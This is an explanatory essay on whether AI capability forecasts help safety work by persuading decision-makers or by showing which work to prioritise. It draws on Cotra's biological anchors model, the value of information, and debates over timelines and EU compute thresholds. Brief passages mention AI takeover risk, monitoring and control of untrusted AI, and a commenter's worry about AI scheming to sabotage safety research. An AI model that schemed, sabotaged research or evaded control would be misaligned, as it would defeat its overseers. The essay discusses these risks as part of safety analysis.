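# Does forecasting AI capabilities make safety work more effective, or show which safety work matters?

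## The two claims and how to tell them apart

Capability forecasting means estimating what AI systems will be able to do and when. A handful of non-profit institutes and independent researchers do much of the public work. Many of them took it up out of concern for AI safety, the effort to prevent accidents, misuse and loss of human control as AI systems grow more capable. Some of their money comes from philanthropic funders who also pay for safety research, so forecasters compete for funding with the people they hope to help. A forecaster's salary could instead pay someone to test safeguards or draft legislation.

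Forecasters make two claims to justify spending on their work. One is that a good forecast persuades governments, companies and funders to act, which raises the value of all safety work. The other is that it shows which safety work is worth doing. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, made both in a single reply in episode 50 (2026) of AXRP, a podcast on AI safety research. He said a concrete scenario helps people prioritise their work if they find it plausible, and also reaches a wide audience because a story feels more pressing than an abstract argument. The two claims are easy to make together, so people rarely separate them, but they require different evidence.

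### Forecasts, models and direct work

Harvard Kennedy School's *How should policymakers use forecasting* (2026) defines forecasting as making structured, probabilistic predictions about future events. A forecaster of AI capabilities might, for example, give a probability that machines will replace programmers in 2031. In AI forecasting, a timeline is a set of such probabilities covering all the years in which a stated capability could arrive.

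Capabilities modelling is the narrower practice of building explicit quantitative models of what drives AI progress, such as computing power, algorithms and spending. A well-known example is the biological anchors model, which Ajeya Cotra published in 2020. Cotra used the human brain as a guide to how much computation it would take to train an AI system able to transform the economy, then estimated when a developer could afford that much.

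Direct work, or object-level work, is research or policy work that itself reduces risk. Examples include an engineer using a weaker, trusted AI system to monitor a stronger one, and a lawyer drafting a requirement to report accidents. A forecast of when the stronger system will arrive reduces risk only if it changes what the engineer, the lawyer or someone who pays them does.

Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, quote the meteorologist Allan Murphy's remark that forecasts have "no intrinsic value" and acquire value by influencing decisions. Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, distinguished three ways a weather forecast can be good: consistency (it matches what the forecaster thinks), quality (it matches what happens) and value (it benefits its users). A forecast of tomorrow's rain can be high in quality but have no value to someone who will stay indoors either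 way.

### Judgments, models and scenarios

Judgmental forecasting means collecting and combining people's probability estimates on precisely worded questions. Eight members of Samotsvety, a team with strong records in forecasting contests, each estimated when an AI system would pass a hard version of the Turing test. In this version, the system must do as well as a human from the top 5 per cent who can consult experts. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, combined their answers in a 2023 review of timeline forecasts and got a median of 2043.

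A model-based forecast derives a date from an explicit model with estimated parameters. Epoch AI's review gave Cotra's model a median of 2052. It also covered Tom Davidson's "semi-informative priors" model, which leaves out the details of the technology, treats past AI research as a run of failed attempts and estimates the chance that the next attempt will succeed. Davidson's model gave only a 20 per cent chance of arrival by 2100, so its median lay well beyond that year. These dates are old, and nobody should plan by them now. But the medians of two careful models of roughly the same event differed by far more than half a century, so a large part of any model-based forecast depends on the choice of model, which takes human judgment. Epoch AI treated judgmental forecasts as all-things-considered views that may take models as inputs, and found that they tended to give earlier dates than the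 models did.

A scenario forecast is a detailed story of how events could unfold. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the scenario *AI 2027*, told Lawfare that it described one of many possible futures, the one its writers thought most likely. He said the real future would probably differ from it in many ways. In an interview with Jasmine Sun, he said that people mostly write fiction to entertain or to prove a point, whereas he was trying to predict what would happen.

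Lifland described to AXRP a statistical problem with prediction by story. Suppose something very strange has a 3 per cent chance of happening each month. A writer who always picks the likeliest next step will leave it out every month, yet the chance that it happens at least once in three years is about two in three. A story made only of likely steps will therefore contain too few strange events. A writer can fix this by adding some, but each particular one will probably never occur. So it makes little sense to grade a scenario line by line, and readers have to ask which parts the writers meant as predictions.

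A single forecast can also combine these kinds. *AI 2027* came with numerical supplements, and the estimates of computing power went more or less straight into the story. The supplements on timelines and on takeoff speed (how fast AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it) came later. They informed the spacing of some milestones but, by Lifland's account, mainly explained the team's reasoning, because moving the plot by a year would have required a lot of rewriting. A reader convinced by the story may therefore not have learned anything from the model behind it.

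### The claims at their strongest

The persuasion claim starts from the fact that most safety work needs someone else's consent. A company has to install the safeguard, and a legislature has to pass the bill. If the people in charge believe dangerous AI is forty years off, they can shelve both and think they have lost nothing. A credible forecast of earlier arrival removes that reason for shelving any safety project, including those nobody has thought of yet, which a single piece of direct research can hardly do.

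Forecasters do try to reach such people. *About Us*, from AI Futures Project, the non-profit behind the *AI 2027* scenario, says the group hopes to start a broad conversation about where AI is heading. It lists congressional staffers, journalists and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among the participants in the group's tabletop exercise, a role-played version of the scenario. In *Comment on forecasting is way overrated and we should stop*, Josh Rosenberg argues that forecasts of AI timelines and risk have greatly affected careers and public debate. He discloses his interest as head of the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which runs large forecasting studies.

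An early version of the idea circulated in 2022 among effective altruists, who try to direct money and careers to where they do the most good. In this version, researchers would get more research done per hour by handing the clearly answerable questions in a project to outside forecasters, whose time costs less and who may answer them better. The same set of proposals also included the persuasion claim, that published estimates from people with good track records would give students and policymakers a reason to take catastrophic risks seriously.

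The prioritisation claim concerns people who already believe AI is dangerous but could easily spend years on the wrong work. CeSIA's *Forecasting*, a textbook chapter on AI safety, gives the standard example: with five years to go, a field should favour measures it can put in place quickly, while with fifty it has room for long theoretical research. Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?*, a research note from a group that studies the transition to advanced AI, compares worlds in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Outreach to school pupils is worth far less in the 2027 world, because the pupils will still be in education then. Supporting a candidate for state office is worth more if the candidate has time to reach higher office. Detailed plans that use existing techniques gain the most value from an early date.

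Forecasts can also help set priorities with information other than dates. In *Powerless Predictions*, Anton Leicht points to the order in which harms arrive. An organisation that expects mass job losses before any catastrophic misuse should build relationships with unions now, because it won't have time to gain credibility on labour issues once they are front-page news. Leicht also thinks that AI policy organisations have so far made little use of such detail. Rosenberg reports that decision-makers often find conditional policy forecasts the most useful. These estimate, for instance, how much a given safeguard would reduce the risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks, which can inform the choice between safeguards without predicting a date.

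### A simple model

Let V be the value that safety work produces:

$$V = U \times R \times \sum_i s_i v_i$$

R is the total amount of money or working time that goes into direct work, and U is the share of results that decision-makers adopt. For each kind of work, $s_i$ is its share of resources, and $v_i$ is the value of a unit of that work, once adopted, in the future that actually occurs. The persuasion effect is a change in U or R, and the prioritisation effect is a change in the $s_i$. A funder who moves money from malaria nets to AI safety because of a forecast increases R, so this counts as persuasion here, even though the funder would call it setting priorities.

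Suppose powerful AI is equally likely to arrive early or late, and the field can do two kinds of work.

| Kind of work | Value if AI arrives early | Value if AI arrives late | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards that companies can install within months | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Slow theoretical research | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |

If R is 100 and U is 0.2, then without a forecast the field does best by putting everything into safeguards, which gives a V of 0.2 × 100 × 3 = 60. A perfect forecast would let the field choose safeguards in the early world and theory in the late one, raising the average from 3 to 4.5 and V to 90. A forecast that changes nobody's choice of work but alarms a government into paying for another 50 units would also raise V to 90 (0.2 × 150 × 3).

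Two different events therefore give the same result, and in both the gain scales with the direct work already under way. If R starts out twice as large, the better choice of work adds 60 to V instead of 30, and so does the same proportional rise in funding. Defenders of forecasting call it a multiplier, which is correct, but the word fits both claims equally well and so doesn't help decide which is true. The two effects also can't simply be added. At the original R, if the forecast both improves the choice and brings in the extra money, V reaches 135, a gain of 75, while the two separate gains of 30 add up to only 60.

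The model leaves out a lot. Real work has diminishing returns, so no sensible funder would put all their money into one kind of work. Some research is also easier to get adopted, so U should differ between kinds of work. None of this affects the points that follow.

### When a forecast is worth nothing, or less

Make one change to the table, so that quick safeguards are worth 6 in the late world instead of 2. They are now the better choice whichever world arrives, and a perfect forecast of the date adds nothing to the choice of work. This is a general result. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, sets out the proof that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967. Write $g(k,j)$ for the probability of learning result $k$ times the expected value of act $j$ given that result. Then

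$$\sum_k \max_j g(k,j) \;\ge\; \max_j \sum_k g(k,j)$$

The left side is the value of choosing after learning the result, and the right side is the value of choosing now. In the original table, these are 4.5 and 3. The difference is the value of information. It is never negative, and it is zero when the same act is best whatever one learns. A forecaster who claims a prioritisation effect therefore has to show that some possible result would have led people to choose different work.

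A forecast improves prioritisation only if it is accurate enough to change what the field should do. In the original table, if the forecast is right 80 per cent of the time in either world, V is 76, compared with 90 for a perfect forecast and 60 for none. Below about 57 per cent, a forecast of late arrival is too weak to justify leaving safeguards for theory, so the field sensibly ignores it and V stays at 60. Trusting a forecast more than it deserves can be worse than having none. If the forecast is no better than a coin toss and the field follows it anyway, V drops to 55. Good's theorem does not rule this out, because its proof assumes, as Skyrms makes explicit, that the decision-maker will update correctly on what the experiment shows.

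Timing also reduces a forecast's value. Millner and Heyen (2017) describe a relief organiser who must have supplies in the right place on Friday and who gets a better hurricane forecast at regular intervals. The value of Sunday's forecast depends on how good the later ones will be and how much it costs to move the supplies again. Researchers are harder to move than supplies, and a forecast that comes after they have finished their doctorates may change very little. If shifting a unit of resources from safeguards to theory loses 1 in the table's units, the perfect forecast raises V to 80 instead of 90.

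Persuasion depends much less on accuracy. A minister who reads that superhuman AI will come in 2027 and pays for a testing institute has done something useful even if the true date is 2032. Lifland told AXRP that many readers of *AI 2027* had, in his view, moved in the right direction, although some fixed on the exact year. But a forecast that is too late may persuade just as well as one that is too early, and so may a forecast with no merit.

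Persuasion can also do damage that the table does not show. Good's proof assumes that running the experiment leaves the world unchanged. Skyrms recalls an Abbott and Costello routine in which Costello checks that a match is dry by lighting it, which uses it up. A public forecast can also change the situation it describes. If companies and governments read that decisive AI is three years away and that the winner will dominate, they may race, and Leicht takes seriously the suspicion that prominent AI forecasts are self-fulfilling. In the model, a race lowers the $v_i$ because everybody has less time. Suppose that the alarming forecast brings in the 50 extra units but the race cuts the average value of the work from 3 to 1.9. V is then 57, so the field is worse off than before despite having 50% more money. Persuasion can also damage credibility, which lowers U. Leicht blames some of the safety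 movement's loss of standing on earlier exaggeration of near-term harms.

### Four questions to ask of a case

A forecast's audience is a rough guide to which claim applies. A forecast can persuade people who had neglected AI risk, but it can mostly only redirect a safety laboratory. The guide can fail when, for example, an official who already wants an AI law uses computing forecasts to decide which companies it should cover. This counts as prioritisation, even though the person is an official and not a safety researcher, because the choice is between versions of direct work.

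Another test is whether the forecast had to be right, which can be checked by imagining the same publication with different numbers. If a scenario set in 2032 would have moved the same people to do the same things, accuracy mattered little and the effect was persuasion. Prioritisation needs only enough accuracy to identify the better choice, so a rough forecast may suffice. *Why forecasting fails decision makers*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the related complaint that forecasters chase small gains in accuracy, while the benefit in a policy meeting comes when two people discover that their estimates are 40 per cent apart.

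One also has to be able to name the choice that changed. Citations and large readerships are evidence that a forecast got attention, but people can read a forecast and carry on as before. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a long-established AI safety organisation, is a firmer example because it switched from one kind of direct work to another. *Powerful Predictions*, a survey of who uses AI forecasts, reports that MIRI shifted its strategy from technical research to governance and public communication in 2023, when AI timelines looked too short for the research to succeed.

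The hardest thing to establish is what would have happened anyway. MIRI's staff had thought about advanced AI for two decades and could watch new models appear like everyone else, so their shorter timelines may owe little to any published forecast. The same doubt applies to an example Rosenberg gives for FRI. In its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, specialists and practised forecasters estimated the chances of various catastrophes and tried to change each other's minds. They expected AI systems to reach the top of most existing benchmarks (standard tests of ability) within a few years, and progress on those benchmarks did not explain their disagreements about AI's impact. Coefficient Giving, a large funder then called Open Philanthropy, later invited proposals for better benchmarks and cited the tournament in its public write-up.

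This is a prioritisation case, because the audience already cared about AI risk and the decision that changed was what to fund. The funding call made sense only if the forecast of saturation was roughly right, whereas the finding about disagreements did not depend on any prediction coming true. It is harder to say how much the tournament added. Rosenberg claims only that it partly inspired the call, based on what people told FRI, and a funder who watched models saturate one test after another might have issued the same call a few months later.

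## Biological anchors, and whether timelines change which work is best

In 2020, before FRI ran its tournament, Open Philanthropy asked Ajeya Cotra, a senior researcher on its staff, to estimate when human-level AI would arrive. The foundation held about $20 billion, which Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 blog essay, describes as probably most of the money in AI safety. A forecast that changed this funder's mind could have changed what a large part of the field worked on, so Cotra's report is a good place to look for evidence that forecasts affect which work gets prioritised.

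In *Draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra (2020) asked for comments on an unfinished version of her report. She called her numbers "very much in flux" and said the conclusions did not yet reflect Open Philanthropy's "institutional view".

### How the model arrived at a date

Cotra was forecasting transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. She measured computation in FLOPs, which are single arithmetic operations. Training GPT-3, an OpenAI language model and the most advanced AI system of 2020, took about $10^{23}$ FLOPs.

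Nobody knows how much computation a transformative system needs, so Cotra based several guesses, which she called anchors, on biology. The lowest is the computation that a human brain performs while a person grows up. The highest is the computation that all animal brains performed over evolutionary history, in case developers have to repeat evolution's search. The middle anchors are based on artificial neural networks with roughly the brain's power, and on a variant whose size is based on the human genome.

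The computation needed to train the brain-sized networks depends on how long a system has to act before anyone can tell whether it did well. If each training example takes a year of activity instead of a second, the same number of examples needs about 30 million times as much computation. Cotra therefore used short, medium and long versions of this anchor, ranging from seconds to years.

She then gave each anchor a weight and combined them. In simplified form, the chance that a developer can afford to train transformative AI by year $t$ is

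$$P(t) = \sum_i w_i\,F_i\big(S(t)\times H(t)\times A_i(t)\big)$$

S is the number of dollars a developer will spend on one training run, and H is the computation a dollar buys. $A_i$ is how much further that computation goes than in 2020 because of better algorithms. $F_i$ is the probability, if anchor $i$ is right, that the total is enough, and $w_i$ is the anchor's weight. Epoch AI notes in its summary of the model that the weights add up to only 90 per cent, because Cotra kept back 10 per cent for the possibility that all the anchors are far too low. P therefore can't rise above 0.9, however cheap computing becomes.

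Falling hardware prices raise H, and larger budgets raise S. Cotra projected both from past growth. She set algorithmic progress separately for each anchor. For the childhood anchor, the median requirement began at about $10^{28}$ FLOP with 2020 algorithms and halved every three and a half years, until it levelled off near $10^{26}$.

Cotra's own median was about 2050, and reviewers who quote the model's output give 2052 or 2053. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved her median to about 2040, with a 15 per cent chance by 2030 and 35 per cent by 2036. She had lowered the bar for what counts as transformative, and she thought it more likely that training on short tasks would be enough. Progress had also been faster than she expected.

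*Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, a 2021 response to the model's best-known critic, treats the biological anchors model as a tool for informing timelines, to be combined with other evidence. An early commenter on the draft thought that everybody should derive their timelines from some variation of the model, since someone who expects a shortage of training data can enter a higher requirement. Another reader replaced each parameter in Cotra's spreadsheet with a personal best guess and got a median of around 2030. The framework made it easy to see where two people disagreed, but the date depended heavily on whose estimates were used.

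### One wrong input

The model's inputs can already be checked against data, although it is too early to test its median forecast, which falls in the 2050s. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective from Astral Codex Ten, draws on John Crox's 2025 comparison of the model's assumptions with Epoch AI's data. The key quantity is effective compute, the computation a developer can afford multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. The model projected that effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year, but it actually grew 10.7-fold a year.

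Suppose a transformative system needs a trillion times the effective compute of GPT-3. Developers would take about 22 years to get there if effective compute grew 3.6-fold a year, and fewer than 12 if it grew 10.7-fold. Most of the difference comes from algorithms. Cotra assumed that algorithmic efficiency would improve by about 30 per cent a year, but the true figure was nearer 200 per cent. Correcting only that number shortens the 22 years to 13.

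Her main evidence was a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown on image recognition. By 2019, developers needed 44 times less computation to match AlexNet, the leading system of 2012, a gain in efficiency of roughly 70 per cent a year. Cotra lowered this rate because she expected slower progress towards a general system, which researchers couldn't optimise for directly as they had for narrow tests of this kind. Later research suggested that she should have raised it instead. The measured speed of algorithmic progress can vary tenfold with the difficulty of the task, and it is faster on hard tasks, where researchers haven't yet found the easy improvements.

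Cotra said that she had spent less time on this input than on any other. Two critics nearly identified the problem. The blogger Nostalgebraist observed that a complicated model could depend on just one or two parameters, and gave algorithmic progress as a secondary example. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, said the model was too confident because Cotra had used single values where she needed ranges. Much of the criticism was about the stranger anchors, which had little effect on the estimate. According to Astral Codex Ten, the estimate barely changes if one keeps only the anchor based on a brain-sized network that learns from tasks lasting hours or days.

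Tom Davidson extended the model in 2023 to allow for AI speeding up AI research, which moved its median from 2053 to 2043. Crox replaced the old growth rates with Epoch AI's and got about 2030. So the model's structure has held up well so far, and for a funder, another month spent studying algorithmic progress would have been more useful than any refinement of the anchors.

### Looking for a grant that changed

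Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, believes the report did harm. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky (2025) asked insiders to challenge his view that long timelines and low estimates of risk had determined how Open Philanthropy spent its money. He recalled its staff telling him in person that, to get funding, MIRI would have to address the outlook represented by Cotra's report and by Joe Carlsmith's estimate that the risk of AI catastrophe was about 5 per cent.

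A researcher who had worked at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Open Philanthropy funded, remembered things differently. They agreed that Open Philanthropy's median in 2020 was "about 30 years" but thought it had made little difference to grants for technical research, because funders nearly always want to act on the possibility that AI arrives early, since worlds where it does are easier to influence. They also recalled an Open Philanthropy employee who refused to share an opinion with the Center for fear that it would tailor its research to please the funder.

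The timing also weakens the case for an effect. By this researcher's account, the foundation began putting serious effort behind the chance of human-level AI within two decades in about 2016, years before Cotra's draft. Replies to the Effective Altruism Forum copy of *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* also weaken the case. One commenter had asked eight people at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute for their timelines in 2017, and the median answer was 2034. Another had the impression that people around Open Philanthropy generally expected AI sooner than Cotra's report did. If so, a funder who took the model literally would have shifted towards work that takes longer to pay off, which now looks like a mistake.

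Neither Yudkowsky's post nor these replies mention a grant or budget that changed because of the report. The foundation's own records may contain one, but the public dispute rests on memories of conversations. A prioritisation effect on the foundation is therefore undocumented, even though the conditions for one were about as good as they get, since the foundation already cared about the question, had money to allocate and had commissioned the model. Yudkowsky alleges something closer to a persuasion effect in reverse, that a respectable estimate of a 10 per cent chance by 2036 calmed people who should have been alarmed.

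### Barnett's case for revising assumptions

Matthew Barnett defended forecasting in a 2023 talk to effective altruists. He was then at Epoch AI and later co-founded a company that aims to automate work. He conceded that it hardly matters whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what human minds can, arrives in 2035 or 2038. He wanted forecasters to revise basic assumptions about what is coming, because those assumptions determine which research can succeed.

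In his example from the field's past, an informed observer in 2013 would probably have expected AGI to be a program that searches through possible actions and picks the best one. By 2018 many people expected a system that learns by trial and error in rich simulated environments, and by 2023 they expected a much larger version of ChatGPT. Someone who designed safeguards around an earlier expectation could have spent years on work that produced nothing useful.

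Barnett's talk discussed the same image-recognition measurement that had misled Cotra. Epoch AI's researchers had redone it with another method and found that the computation needed halved about every nine months. But nobody knew how quickly it was falling for AI in general. Some improvements, such as a better general training procedure, help with every task, but others, such as tidying up one collection of images, don't carry over.

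Nobody knew what caused the algorithmic progress, either. Perhaps researchers find better algorithms mostly by thinking, in which case AI systems could take over that work and speed up further progress. Or perhaps researchers mostly try things until something works, and progress depends on having enough hardware to run the experiments. Someone who wants to slow AI down should focus on controlling access to chips if hardware is the main driver, and on where the best scientists work if software is. In the later Epoch AI figures, affordable computation grows 3.6-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, so hardware and software contribute almost equally. The figures don't show whether the software gains came from insight or from experiments.

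His next question was about transfer learning, or how much training on one task helps with another. Robotics has progressed slowly partly because good data on physical movement is scarce. If a system can learn most of what it needs from internet video, capable robots could follow soon after capable chatbots. Otherwise, AI may become brilliant at mathematics years or decades before machines can handle objects as reliably as a small child. An AI that is far cleverer than people but can't act physically poses different dangers and would call for different safeguards.

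Barnett borrowed an argument about takeoff speed from Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher. In a fast takeoff, almost nobody outside today's small safety community will have time to respond, so that community has to solve the whole problem. In a slow takeoff, far more people will join in as the danger becomes obvious. Today's researchers should then work on the problems that can't wait and leave the newcomers the ones they will be able to solve themselves.

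The answer to each of these questions could change what someone should work on, while choosing between 2035 and 2038 would not. Barnett did not name a team that had switched, though. The takeoff argument also depends on a forecast of human behaviour, since a slow takeoff gives companies and governments time to solve the easier problems but doesn't guarantee that they will use it.

### Elmore's objection

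Holly Elmore thinks people in AI safety already know enough about timelines. She leads PauseAI US, which protests and lobbies for an indefinite halt to developing the most advanced models. In *Enough about AI timelines*, Elmore (2025) argued that the danger had clearly been too great and too close for at least two years. She wrote that a plan upset by every new forecast is probably a bad plan, and that its owner should look for one that works across a wide range of timelines.

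She had also seen people make worse decisions because of forecasts. They gave up projects that might not have their full effect until 2029, then spent months looking for something faster that was usually worse. They were treating the median as a deadline, although half of the probability lies beyond it and most projects do some good before they reach their full effect.

Good's theorem implies that Elmore is right about any choice where one intervention is best at every date. But an intervention can be useful at every date without always being the best use of people and money. Some commenters thought that even a pause campaign needed forecasts. One, calebp, wanted to know how soon a frightening accident might come and how quickly the movement should spend its funds. Another raised Carl Shulman's worry that pushing for a pause too early could spoil the chance of getting one when it matters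 most. Elmore replied that people need time to get used to the idea and that a campaign gains political capital with time and conversation. If she is right, starting now is best for her organisation on any timeline, but that doesn't settle what is best for most people in the field, who don't run a pause campaign.

The most detailed reply came from the commenter tlevin, who agreed that people plan too much around a single median year but listed decisions that a better forecast would change. All of these decisions depend on when governments and companies will make the most important choices about AI.

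| Decision | If the key choices come soon | If they come later |
|---|---|---|
| Which politicians to approach | People in or close to the US administration of 2025 | Their possible successors too |
| Public communication or research | Decision-makers will still remember what people told them in 2025 | They may have forgotten, so research and training gain value |
| Graduate school or a job now | Being away is costly | There is time for the degree to pay off |
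| When philanthropists should spend | The case for saving is weak | The case for saving is stronger |
| Safety research on current models | Future models will probably resemble them | The results may not carry over |

These effects all change the priorities of people who already take the risk seriously. Another commenter, OscarD, illustrated the political effect by saying that an adviser who expects transformative AI before January 2029 should learn to talk to Republicans, while one who expects it later has about an even chance of needing to talk to Democrats.

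tlevin's other argument was about persuasion. Most people with power over AI don't share the safety community's expectations, and models of timelines had helped to bring some of them round. Elmore doubted that dates were good for this, because they cause panic and invite people to quibble with the forecast when they could be facing the evidence.

Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, thought that people should plan differently for timelines of two, five and twenty years, or far longer, but that finer distinctions often don't matter. He thought the evidence was so weak that the best anyone could do was give each timeline a decent probability and adjust the probabilities slightly as news arrived. Benjamin Todd, who writes career advice, also saw no reason to adjust monthly, but he thought expected timelines had shortened so much between 2022 and 2024 that many people should reconsider their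 plans.

### How much a date decides

An essay in the newsletter Multiplier uses a worked example to show how coarse the relevant differences are. Someone must choose between starting a policy job in January 2027 and first taking a two-year master's degree, which would make each later year of work through 2036 40 per cent more useful. If transformative AI arrives at the end of 2033 and ends the useful part of the career, the two options are exactly equal, because five years worth 1.4 each add up to seven ordinary years.

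A single date is a poor guide, however, so the essay instead uses a distribution of when the important decisions will happen. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt puts 15 per cent of their importance before 2029, 25 per cent in 2029–2032 and 20 per cent in 2033–2036. Starting work immediately then scores 15 + 25 + 20 = 60, slightly less than the degree, which scores 1.4 × (25 + 20) = 63.

A year of work may do more good when time is short, because fewer people are working on the problem and the likely companies and politicians are already known. That would change the answer again. If work before 2029 is worth three times as much, the job scores 90 and the degree 63, and any multiplier above 1.2 favours the job. With a multiplier of three and the later shares unchanged, a forecast would have to cut the early share from 15 per cent to below 6 per cent before the degree scored higher again.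 A modest update to the timeline therefore wouldn't change the student's choice, as Nanda would expect. The choice depends more on the multiplier than on the forecast, but the figure of three comes from an internal survey on a slightly different question, and the essay concedes that it could be totally wrong.

The multiplier is an estimate of leverage, the good that a given effort does if AI arrives at a particular time. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) has the full argument behind the group's comparison of the 2027, 2035 and 2045 worlds. Let $p$ be the probability that humanity avoids a takeover by AI systems, and $v$ the value of the future if it does. Then

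$$\text{takeover impact} = \Delta p \times v \qquad\qquad \text{trajectory impact} = p \times \Delta v$$

Takeover impact comes from making a takeover less likely. Trajectory impact comes from making the future better if there is no takeover, for example by preventing a group of people from using AI to stage a coup.

People who favour planning for early arrival usually have $\Delta p$ in mind. The risk is higher and fewer people are working on it, so there is more left for each of them to remove. Forethought's complaint is that they leave out $v$, which also depends on the date. Two of its researchers estimated $v$ as a chain of probabilities, each conditional on the ones before. One of them gave these figures:

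| Given no AI takeover, the probability that … | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tiny group controls nearly all resources | 76% | 80% | 75% |
| Humanity avoids other catastrophes | 97% | 96% | 95% |
| People with good enough values hold power | 57% | 65% | 55% |
| They reflect and bargain well | 50% | 55% | 40% |
| Product | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.16 |

Forethought prints 0.14 for 2045, but the four figures multiply to 0.16. The order is the same either way. Very early arrival probably means a fast takeoff, which gives a few people their best chance to seize power. Late arrival makes China more likely to lead, and both researchers think extreme concentration of power is more likely if China leads. The other researcher got 0.044, 0.068 and 0.043. Both therefore rate 2035 best, but they differ about fourfold on how good the future is likely to be.

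On these numbers, the future is worth 30 to 50 per cent more in the 2035 world than in the 2027 world. Someone who could cut the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 world should therefore plan for 2027 only if they could cut it by about 1.5 points in the 2027 world. Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately plausibly meet this condition.

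Funders probably don't, because with so little time they would struggle to find good uses for tens of billions of dollars. New projects have to hire and train staff. Resources would also grow in the meantime. The effective altruism community has grown by 10 to 25 per cent a year, and eight more years at that rate would make it two to six times as large. In a slow takeoff, funders might even be able to buy the labour of human-level AI researchers under human control. Forethought therefore advises funders who want to prevent a takeover to concentrate on worlds nearer 2035. For trajectory work it tentatively favours 2045, because humanity is more likely to have avoided a takeover by then and an improvement to the future is more likely to matter.

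So a forecast can affect priorities, and the same one could reasonably lead a researcher and a funder to choose different work. But the dates are eight and ten years apart, and the conclusion depends on guesses about coups, Chinese politics and human values that are much shakier than any estimate of when AI will arrive. Forethought's researchers admit that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have ranked 2027 first. They consider the reminder to count $v$ more important than the numbers.

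### Which research AI will speed up first

A forecast can also help researchers choose what to work on without giving a date. In January 2026 a researcher published a model on the Effective Altruism Forum that ranks ten areas of AI research, five in capabilities and five in safety, by how soon AI is likely to speed them up tenfold. If capabilities research speeds up first, a decade's worth of capabilities progress could happen in one year while safety research continues at roughly its present pace. If safety research speeds up first, researchers may solve the main safety problems before anyone urgently needs the solutions.

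The researcher scored each area from 1 to 10 on seven factors, averaging personal ratings with those of three AI models, and then took a weighted mean of the factors. Fields with short tasks, routine engineering and clear signs of success scored high. Capabilities areas averaged 6.45 and safety areas 5.21. Software that lets a model act as an agent scored highest, at 7.35, and the theory of alignment (how to make an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend) scored lowest, at 4.04. The highest-scoring safety areas were tests for dangerous capabilities and methods for controlling untrusted AI. Finding better algorithms for a model's initial training scored only 5.37, because the researcher thought progress there depended mainly on hardware. Barnett's question about experiments and insight therefore also affects which field AI will help first.

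The researcher spent about a week on the model and warned that it was sensitive to the weights. One commenter suspected that the result was driven by scheming, the danger that an AI system deliberately sabotages safety research. Removing that factor narrows the gap only from 1.2 points to 0.9. Recalculating without feedback quality, meaning how easily a researcher can tell success from failure, nearly closes the gap, with averages of 5.9 for safety and 6.0 for capabilities.

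The same commenter also thought the model was wrong about how long the work takes. Developers of very capable systems will have to test them on tasks that last weeks or months, which slows every experiment, while much safety research can use tasks that take minutes or hours. Safety research could therefore benefit earlier than the scores indicate.

Even so, the model leads to specific advice. Safety researchers should turn vague problems into ones with measurable success, write detailed proposals that AI systems can carry out later, and build tools for automating their own experiments. Better measures of success would help safety research whichever field speeds up first, so that part of the advice hardly depends on the forecast. Which field speeds up first matters more for another of the researcher's proposals, that a company should use each new AI model only for safety research for a month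 before using it to improve capabilities. The company would give up a month of progress, and it has much less reason to do so if safety research will speed up first anyway.

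## Epoch AI's computing data and the thresholds in AI law

The growth rates that exposed the error in Cotra's model came from Epoch AI, which keeps a public database of AI models and the computation used to train them. Since 2023, lawmakers have used this quantity, usually called training compute, to decide which models to regulate. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a law or policy places duties on a developer. These thresholds brought a variable from capabilities modelling into law, so they are a good place to look for the influence of the people who measure it.

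### Counting the operations

Anyone can estimate the training compute of an ordinary large language model from two numbers. One is P, the number of parameters, which are the values that training adjusts. The other is D, the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in the training run. For each token, a parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes its prediction and about four more when the training program works out how to change the parameter. The total is therefore

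$$C \approx 6 \times P \times D$$

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

$$6 \times (4.05 \times 10^{11}) \times (1.56 \times 10^{13}) \approx 3.8 \times 10^{25}$$

The other method estimates computation from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the training time, the peak speed of a chip and the share of that speed achieved in practice. Meta used 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, each capable of about $10^{15}$ operations a second. At 40 per cent of peak speed, they would need 67 days to perform $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ operations. That is plausible, since leading training runs usually last two to four months, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025). The paper also compares the two methods on 23 models, using Epoch AI's data, and finds that their estimates differ by a factor of about 1.4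 on average.

Many developers publish too little information for either method. In those cases, Epoch AI searches public leaderboards for models that score at least as well as the weakest model known to have passed $10^{25}$ operations, and estimates their compute from whatever information it can find. These estimates are much less certain than the one for Llama.

### Where the lines are

The EU AI Act has a stricter tier for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Commission presumes that a model trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations is as capable as the most advanced models and belongs in this tier. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. The developer can argue that the model is less capable than its compute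 suggests. The Commission can also add a model below the threshold to the tier if its capabilities or impact warrant it. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

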